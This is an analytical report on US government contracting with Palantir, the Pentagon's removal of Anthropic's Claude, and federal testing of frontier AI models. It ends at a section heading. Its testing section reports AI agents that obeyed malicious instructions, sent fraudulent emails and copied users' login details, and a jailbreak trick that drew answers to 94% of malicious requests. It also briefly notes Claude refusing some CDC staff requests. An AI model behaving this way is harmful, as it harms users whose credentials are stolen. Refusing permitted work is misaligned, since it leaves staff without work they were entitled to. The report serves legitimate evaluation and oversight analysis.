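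In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a military function) was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a continuing place in the defense budget. He wrote that the change would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop the system and integrate it with others. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 to give more people access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*.

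Stable funding lets commanders train people on Maven and build plans around it. It could also make Palantir harder for a rival to displace, because the Pentagon has given one company's product a permanent place. A program of record can change suppliers, but switching becomes more disruptive as more people are trained on Maven.

### The Army agreement and follow-on awards

The Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir in 2025 that replaced 75 separate contracts. It lets the Army buy up to $10 billion of software and services over ten years but doesn't require it to spend the full amount.

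The Army expected the agreement to bring volume discounts, speed up orders and remove resellers' fees. These goals are reasonable, since the Army was buying Palantir's software dozens of times over, but they don't show whether the resulting prices are good. The agreement also makes it easier for an Army office to order from Palantir than to run a competition that a rival might win.

In 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, awarded Palantir a production contract without competition. The contract was for GARNET, a platform on which analysts create their own data tools. Palantir had already built the agency a prototype of it. BAE Systems protested the award.

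The agency responded by changing its legal justification, as Washington Technology's *New defense law helps NGA fend off contract protest* (2025) reported. It had first relied on a rule for cases where only one company can do the work, but switched to a newer law that allows a production award without competition if the agency held a competition for the prototype. The NGA also agreed to review the contract's scope and length to encourage future competition.

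This law makes sense when companies have competed to build a prototype and the winner's works, because starting again with a different product would be wasteful. But rivals may have had no reason to bid seriously for a small experiment that later turned into a five-year contract. These flexible prototype and production deals, known as other transaction agreements, grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't systematically track how many prototypes lead to production contracts, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push*.

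### Work for civilian agencies

Palantir's civilian work covers many of the most sensitive records that the government holds:

- **Immigration.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used Palantir's case-management software since 2014. In 2025 it ordered ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose people for deportation and track departures, for about $30 million.
- **Health.** The Department of Health and Human Services used Foundry during the COVID-19 pandemic to combine hospital data and plan vaccine deliveries. In 2022 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention merged several of these systems in a five-year deal worth up to $443 million.
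- **Tax.** The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators signed a contract in 2018, worth up to $99 million, for software that finds connections among tax, banking and other records.
- **Agriculture.** The Department of Agriculture awarded Palantir the One Farmer, One File program without competition. It also used the company's software to manage employees' return to the office, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*.

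These projects use similar technology but carry different risks. A mismatched record in a vaccine system might send doses to the wrong clinic, while one in an immigration system could send officers to the wrong person's home. The immigration agency therefore needs stronger checks on data quality and a quicker way for people to challenge mistakes.

### The disputes with the Defense Intelligence Agency

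Palantir has continued to use the 1994 law against agencies that prefer to develop their own systems. Since 2025 it has challenged three projects at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries:

| Project | Palantir's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, 2025 | The DIA planned a sole-source award to another company without enough market research | The DIA agreed to reconsider, and GAO dismissed the protest |
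| MARS, May 2026 | The DIA was paying to build a military intelligence database from scratch, with unreliable results | GAO dismissed what was probably this protest on 3 June |
| ASTRA, July 2026 | The DIA wanted custom software for technical research although Palantir had a commercial product | The DIA withdrew its request for bids on 24 July to review its strategy |

The ASTRA dispute quickly went in Palantir's favor. Washington Technology reported that the company filed its protest on 20 July and a ruling was due by 28 October. The DIA withdrew four days after the filing. GAO later dismissed a Palantir protest against the DIA. That protest probably concerned ASTRA, although GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (Unknown)* (2026) does not identify the project.

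The result of the MARS protest is less clear. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (47QFCA26R0023)* (2026) lists the case under the General Services Administration's buying arm and doesn't name the system. OrangeSlices AI's *Protest Dismissed* notes that a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the company lost, because agencies often fix the alleged problem before GAO rules.

The DIA denied ignoring commercial products. Its spokesperson told Axios that MARS used mostly off-the-shelf software in a "modular open system architecture", meaning the agency could replace individual parts. If that is accurate, the disagreement is about whether to assemble several commercial products or buy one platform that provides most of the functions. The first approach needs more skilled staff and may take longer (MARS had already been in development for eight years). The second can be faster but gives one supplier much more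 influence over the system.

A senior Trump national security official told Axios that he wouldn't be surprised by "swift action" to let any interested company compete, and that officials could even cancel MARS. The DIA might have had good technical reasons for its design, but such comments pressured the agency to give way before anyone had ruled on those reasons.

### How much of the money comes without competition

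Palantir's US government revenue was $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 90% from a year earlier. Palantir told investors that its US business brought in $1.9 billion in the third quarter, with more coming from commercial customers than from the government for the first time. Government revenue was therefore at most about $950 million, a limit well above the second-quarter figure.

Defense One cited data from GovTribe, a company that tracks federal contracts, showing that agencies had committed $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024. About half came through contracts awarded without competition. The total looks low next to Palantir's reported revenue, perhaps because public records omit classified contracts and subcontracts. The true share awarded without competition could therefore be higher or lower.

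Across the government, contracts without competition made up 14.8% of awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6% a year earlier. The noncompetitive share of Palantir's work appears much larger, though the comparison is rough because the government-wide figure may be based on the number of awards rather than their dollar value. A high share doesn't prove favoritism, because agencies sometimes have good reasons to return to the company that built a system, and some of the earlier contracts may have been competitive.

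Feinberg renewed the argument on 4 August 2026 with a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He instructed the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller to provide as much as $243.9 million for Palantir's services until the end of March 2027. They also had to look for money, together with the military departments, to cover the period from April 2027 to December 2028. If all $243.9 million was new spending, it would add roughly 11% to Palantir's US government revenue at the second-quarter rate.

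Feinberg's reason was that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining "critical munitions and delivery vehicles". He said this had already improved their processes. The Pentagon could have a strong case if Palantir's software was finding the causes of missile shortages and if switching companies would interrupt that work. But Feinberg named no product or contract and gave no figures for the improvement.

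Critics focused on the memo's lack of a legal justification. Federal law requires competition by default, with exceptions for cases such as urgent needs or a single capable supplier. A contracting officer must explain in writing which exception applies and certify that the explanation is accurate. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, acknowledged that Feinberg might only have been asking subordinates for ideas. But he said the memo's omission of the requirement suggested that officials either did not know about it or saw no need to repeat it, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*.

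A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department routinely issued similar ones for other companies, but declined to name one. The official linked the memo to Business Operators for National Defense, a program that brings private-sector executives into military buying to speed up production.

Officials' investments in Palantir added to the suspicion. The Next Web reported that at least 100 administration officials had some investment in the company, and that President Trump had disclosed a holding worth at least $1 million. It found no Palantir holding in Feinberg's disclosures, and his former investment firm did not appear to own a stake. None of this shows that anyone's investments influenced the memo.

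Feinberg's instruction did not award a contract. The Pentagon could pay Palantir through a new sole-source award, which would need the written justification. It might instead place orders under an existing contract, such as the Army agreement, if the work fits that contract's scope. Those orders could be lawful without a new competition, and outsiders might never see why the Pentagon chose Palantir for this job.

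## Can the government inspect, control and replace Palantir's software?

Agencies can inspect much of what Palantir's software does and set most of the rules for using it, but replacing it would be slow and expensive. An agency that can't readily switch to another product has little leverage when its inspectors find a fault. Without inspection, it may never learn that it has a reason to switch.

### What an Army inspector found

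The most detailed public account of the government inspecting a system that includes Palantir software concerns the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to give soldiers and commanders a shared picture of a battle. In 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said a version was working in a field test eight weeks later.

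In a memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote that the Army had to treat it as "very high risk" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. An enemy who got in could therefore have stayed hidden for a long time.

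The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli blamed haste as well as engineering, describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

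Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" of a normal development process. A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that only one application still had flaws and that many problems had taken days or weeks to fix. He had earlier said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army in "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

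Palantir's reply may be accurate, but it doesn't address the main complaint. Chiulli's worst findings concerned the whole network, and a platform's access restrictions and logging give no protection until someone turns them on. The quick repairs suggest that many of the faults were missing settings or unfinished work rather than deep design errors, but the public evidence for those repairs is mostly statements by Garciga and the contractors.

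The inspection partly worked, because Chiulli had the authority to assess the system, found its faults while it was still a prototype and described them bluntly. Congress noticed too, and The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft defense bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until lawmakers had proof that the system worked.

By August 2026 the Army had a more thorough process, according to *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026). Officials said every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. In October Anduril won a five-year contract to bring NGC2 to more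 units, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

Inspectors can learn a lot without reading a company's source code. They can log in as an ordinary soldier, try to open a restricted file and see whether the log recorded the attempt. Frequent updates make inspection harder. Garciga told Stone that the Army might soon give Palantir's federal cloud service, on which NGC2 relies, a "continuous" authorization that would let updates go out faster. Soldiers would get security fixes sooner, but the Army would then depend on staff who watch the scans every day and understand the results.

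### Who owns the code, the data and the rules

Palantir owns its code and sells agencies a license to use it. Under the Pentagon's buying rules, the government's rights in custom software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it can generally use, change and share the code as it likes. If the government and the contractor both paid, the government can normally give the code to another contractor for government work. For commercial software, the government usually accepts the same license as other customers, and that license rarely includes the source code.

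Palantir enforced the preference for commercial products in court in 2016. When the Army buys such a product, it gets finished software sooner, but it usually has no right to alter the code or give it to a competitor.

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, object that taxpayers helped fund the development of the Maven Smart System, while Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military and its allies. Public funding doesn't settle who should own the system, because Palantir had already built much of the underlying technology for other customers. The Pentagon may also have negotiated wider rights over the parts built specifically for Maven. Outsiders can't easily check because, according to DefenseScoop, the government classifies much of the information about Palantir's pricing and military work.

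The agency owns its records and can insist on getting them back, which Palantir advertises as a strength. According to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026), the company launched a service in June 2026 for running Nvidia's open models in secure government environments, and promised customers data portability, a right to erasure and full auditability. An agency can test the portability promise by exporting a sample of its records and asking another company to load it.

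The data model, meaning the matching rules, links and permitted actions, is harder to move to another system. The benefits agency may have written all of it and may formally own it, but it runs on Palantir's software. Engineers could probably move pipelines written in common programming languages, but they would have to rebuild screens, actions and permissions made with Palantir's own tools.

In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that New York City's police department was replacing Palantir's software with its own system, and that the two sides disagreed about how to transfer the analysis that officers had produced with the software. The police already had their original records, but they also wanted the connections their analysts had found, in a format that another program could read.

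Agencies decide which employees may use a system and for what, within the law. A supplier can add its own limits through the contract or the product itself. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

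An agency can renegotiate a contractual limit before it disrupts any work, but a limit built into the model stops work as soon as the model refuses a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

### When leaving a supplier pays

An agency can work out whether it faces vendor lock-in by comparing the cost of migration with the total it would save over the years it will use the new product. Switching is worthwhile only if the saving is larger.

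Suppose the benefits agency pays $40 million a year for Palantir's platform, and a rival offers an equally good one for $30 million a year. Moving the data, rebuilding the screens and retraining the staff would cost $60 million. (All of these figures are invented.) Switching would save the agency $10 million a year, so it would break even after six years and be $40 million ahead after ten. If it expected to use the new platform for only four years, it would lose $20 million and should stay with Palantir.

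The cost of migration also lets the current supplier charge more than a rival. Spread over four years, the $60 million migration costs $15 million a year, so Palantir could charge up to $45 million a year before the $30 million rival became cheaper. Spread over ten years, the migration costs $6 million a year, and Palantir's limit falls to $36 million. Officials who plan only for the next short contract therefore let their current supplier charge more.

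A real migration could cost more. If the agency had to run both platforms for a year while it checked the new one, the overlap would add $30 million, and the agency would need nine years of savings to break even. Every office that joins the old platform in the meantime raises the cost. Still, an agency may be right to switch at a loss if it can't make the current product secure.

The military has long had trouble switching suppliers. GAO found that some weapon programs depended on a single supplier because the Pentagon had not obtained enough rights to technical data. Suppliers had delivered thousands of data items to these programs, and staff struggled to check whether the items were complete and accurate. The review did not cover Palantir, but a lack of rights can also leave the government dependent on one software supplier.

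Migration would probably be the largest burden in replacing Maven, which every combatant command already uses. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If Sankar is right, a command that left Maven would need either an equally fast replacement or dozens of planners it may no longer have.

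The Army tried to keep its choice of suppliers open when it began NGC2. It paid Anduril and Lockheed Martin to build rival software prototypes and tested them in two divisions. Army officials said using several suppliers would let them revisit their decisions later, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

The Army has since narrowed that choice for the part that would be hardest to replace, the common data layer that supplies information to NGC2's applications. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of this layer. The layer includes Palantir's Foundry and Anduril's own software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). A common layer makes it easier to swap one map application for another, because both can read the same data. But replacing the layer itself could disrupt every application that relies on it.

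The Army can't yet work out whether such a replacement would be worth the cost. GAO found in August that the Army had no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost and no schedule showing which units would receive it in each year after fiscal 2027. Equipping one division costs more than $1 billion, and the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce both the estimate and the schedule.

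### The dispute over Claude

The removal of Anthropic's Claude from Maven is a rare real-world test of how easily the Pentagon can replace part of an AI system. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

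The disagreement began that fall, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in warfare without human control, and that AI enables surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

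Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that no single private company should control the military's rules and policies. This is a serious argument, because elected officials, unlike a supplier's executives, answer for military decisions. But it is a better argument for choosing another supplier than for punishing the one that refused.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, by early September,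 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to fight in two courts. One law, section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, section 4713, lets agency heads exclude risky products from their technology purchases. The courts have so far reached opposite results:

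| Date in 2026 | Court | Designation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Section 3252 | Blocked it while the case continued |
| April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Section 4713 | Refused to pause it |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Section 3252 | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Section 4713 | Upheld it by two votes to one |

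The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery. The government's lawyers later backed away from that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

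The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more deference. In April it refused to pause the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military buying during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. In September it upheld the designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk that the law covers.

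On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

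The government has also described the section 3252 designation more narrowly in court than Hegseth did in public. Hegseth had banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers and as a general tool to write software for the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley listed these statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

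### Replacing a model and replacing the platform

Sankar told CBS on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, with no operational impact. He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building applications chose among them.

But two weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Those reports, from Reuters and Fortune, date from March, soon after the removal order, while Sankar spoke about a month after the deadline. Claude may well have been difficult to remove in the spring and gone by the fall.

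Sankar is in a good position to know whether Maven still uses Claude, so his statement is reasonable evidence that the model was replaced. It is weak evidence that the change had "no operational impact". Supporting that claim would require comparing how accurately and quickly staff worked before and after the change, and the Pentagon has not published such a comparison. Sankar also has a business reason to make switching sound easy, since he credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

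Replacing a model is a much smaller job than replacing the platform around it. At the benefits agency, engineers would connect the new model to the same tools and rewrite some instructions. Assessors would repeat the tests with planted letters and old claims, and the authorizing official would review the change. Caseworkers might notice different wording in the drafts, but their screens, records and permissions would stay the same.

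To replace the platform, the agency would have to rebuild the pipelines, match millions of records again, recreate every permission and retrain all the caseworkers. The Pentagon would have to do similar work to replace Maven, but on classified networks at headquarters around the world and without interrupting operations.

Claude's removal is therefore weak evidence of whether the Pentagon could replace Palantir. It may even have strengthened Palantir's position. When several companies' models can do the same job, they have to compete on price and quality, but all of them reach Maven's users through Palantir's platform. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued his "Funding Palantir" memo in August, before the 180 days for removing Claude had run out. If no private company should control the military's rules, the Pentagon has even more reason to worry about a supplier it could not replace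 in 180 days.

### Staff who move between Palantir and the government

People who understand Palantir's software well enough to question it have often worked for the company. Greg Barbaccia joined Palantir in 2010, became its head of intelligence and investigations, and left in January 2020, according to MeriTalk. He was federal chief information officer from January 2025 until his return to Palantir. While in that post, he also became federal chief AI officer and acting head of GSA's technology services, as Alder reported in *Outgoing federal CIO Greg Barbaccia will return to Palantir*.

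He is one of many people who have moved between Palantir and the government. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, found in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) that Palantir had hired veterans of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. The report also describes frequent moves between the company and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military operations. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, runs Palantir's defense business. In the other direction, Trump nominated Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, for the State Department's top economic post, and later chose Michael LoSapio to lead CISA. Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

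Such moves can help the government, because a former Palantir engineer may know which permission settings customers usually get wrong and which features are worth paying for. Agencies have few other people who know this. But an official who hopes to work for a supplier later may treat it leniently now, even without an explicit deal, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that has happened.

Federal ethics law deals with the problem at several stages of a career:

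| Stage | Main rule | Application to Barbaccia |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the government | For a year after leaving an employer, an official normally stays out of contracts and other specific matters involving it | No effect, because he had left Palantir five years earlier |
| Serving in office | A criminal law bars officials from working on particular matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or exemption | Relevant if he owned a significant amount of Palantir stock |
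| Looking for a job | The same law treats a company's interests as the official's own once they are negotiating over a job | He had to step back from matters affecting Palantir once talks began |
| After leaving | A former official may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter that he or she worked on substantially; a two-year ban covers other specific matters that were under the official's responsibility in the final year | He may work for Palantir, but may not represent it to the government on those matters |

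Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their former agency on any subject. That ban probably covers Barbaccia until the end of August 2027. It does not stop a former official from giving behind-the-scenes advice to colleagues who lobby the agency.

Under a separate, stricter procurement law, someone who served as the contracting officer or program manager on a contract worth more than $10 million, or who chose the winner, generally can't accept pay from that contractor for a year. The law would apply to Barbaccia only if he had played such a role in an award to Palantir. The federal chief information officer mainly sets policy and doesn't normally choose the winners of agencies' contracts.

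The rules would affect LoSapio more, because he would come to CISA directly from Palantir. President Biden's ethics pledge barred appointees from specific matters involving their former employers for two years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Under the standard one-year rule, LoSapio would normally have to let someone else decide whether to order an agency to disconnect a Palantir product. Ethics officials could authorize him to take part if they judged that the government's need outweighed doubts about his impartiality.

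The rules are weakest on general policy. A government-wide memorandum on how agencies buy data platforms could be worth more to Palantir than any single contract. But it isn't a specific matter between the government and one company, so the one-year rule on former employers and the lifetime ban don't apply to it. A former official who helped write such a policy could lobby their old office to change it in Palantir's favor once the one-year ban on lobbying that office ended.

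## Can government staff test the models of frontier AI companies?

Government staff can test frontier models, but only when the companies let them, because no federal law requires companies to take part. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center has stopped publishing its results, and its whole budget would pay for only about 40 people.

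### What a serious test needs

An assessor who plants test letters in the benefits agency's system is checking whether one system does one job safely, while someone testing a frontier model is looking for the most harmful thing it could help anyone do, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a chemical weapon. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have found a way to reveal it.

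Testers need the model before its release, while the company can still add protections or wait. Afterwards, the company can change the version on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Testers' access to a version with fewer safeguards is also important, because a public chatbot normally refuses dangerous requests, so testing it mainly measures how well the refusals hold. The refusals could fail later if someone finds a way around them or steals the model. NIST says that companies frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards.

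Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill. The tester writes the instructions, gives the model tools such as a command line, and decides how long it may keep trying, and these choices can change the score. The center's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) attributes this to probable differences in instructions, tools and budgets.

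Longer attempts use more computing power. The center's hacking test has 285 challenges, and in 2026 the center set a budget of one million tokens for each (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the center weights its count of them). One run through all of them could use 285 million tokens, and the center has to repeat the run for every model it compares.

Subject experts have to judge the answers. A programmer can see whether a hacking attempt worked, but a chemist has to judge whether a plausible recipe would produce anything. Some experts also need classified knowledge, because they have to know a secret to recognize that a model has worked it out. Tests by these experts have to run on secure computers, which the center's agreements with companies allow. The center gets some of this expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists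 from several agencies.

### From safety institute to testing center

The Biden administration set up the center at NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

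The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't require the institute to tell the public about its tests and didn't cover other frontier companies. A company could also become less willing to cooperate if a report embarrassed it, so a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

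The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, dropping the word "safety", and renegotiated both agreements to match its priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements on 5 May 2026. These new agreements cover research and tests before and after release, including tests in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) also reported.

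### What the center found in Chinese models

The center's most detailed recent publications are about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the first came out in September 2025. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standardized tests), including private ones that the center had built with universities and other agencies.

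The security results were the most useful for an agency choosing a model. In a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails or copied users' login details. When testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

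In April 2026 the center tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The center found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

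The reason for the disagreement shows up in the scores:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges selected by the center | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language; tasks not public | 44% | 60% |
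| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles; tasks not public | 46% | 63% |

V4 nearly matched Opus on the science questions, which are public, but scored well below it on the two sets of tasks that developers could not easily have seen. Developers can tune a model for a well-known test, and copies of the questions may end up in its training data. A government that relied on companies' own scores could therefore misjudge how far a rival had advanced.

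To combine the benchmarks, the center borrowed a method from school testing. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from which tasks each model solves. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), or 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The center then converts ability into points, and every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

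V4 scored 800, Opus scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These estimates depend on debatable choices, such as giving each of the five fields equal weight. V4's hacking score is also less certain than the others, because the center estimated it from only some of the challenges.

The cost results suggest that politics did not decide the findings. In 2025 an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". But in 2026 the center reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

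Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center didn't need the company's permission to test them. Finding a serious flaw in an unreleased American model that its developer was eager to launch would be a harder test of the center's independence.

### Thirty days, if the company agrees

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST only advises on the design.

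The review period is shorter and earlier than some coverage implied. It lasts up to 30 days, so a company could offer the government less time, and it ends on the day the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described it as up to 30 days before a model's "wider release". For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the period would have ended with the limited release in April 2026, about two months before a public version came out. An earlier draft of the order reportedly set the period at 90 days.

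The order requires agencies to create the framework but doesn't require companies to use it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service saw three ways the framework could miss a dangerous model: its developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order also provided no new money.

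Another gap is that the classified process measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the hacking tests would help attackers and let companies train their models to score as they wished. But an outside reviewer with a security clearance could check the tests without making them public.

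The government has also kept the framework secret. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House met the companies on 4 August and had no plan to release the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the framework that month but had still not published it in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The national cyber director's office still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check which companies take part or how long the government's reviews last.

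Officials do have stronger powers. In June 2026, export controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company that has seen a competitor lose its worldwide market for several weeks may therefore feel less free to refuse a voluntary review.

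### The order to stop publishing

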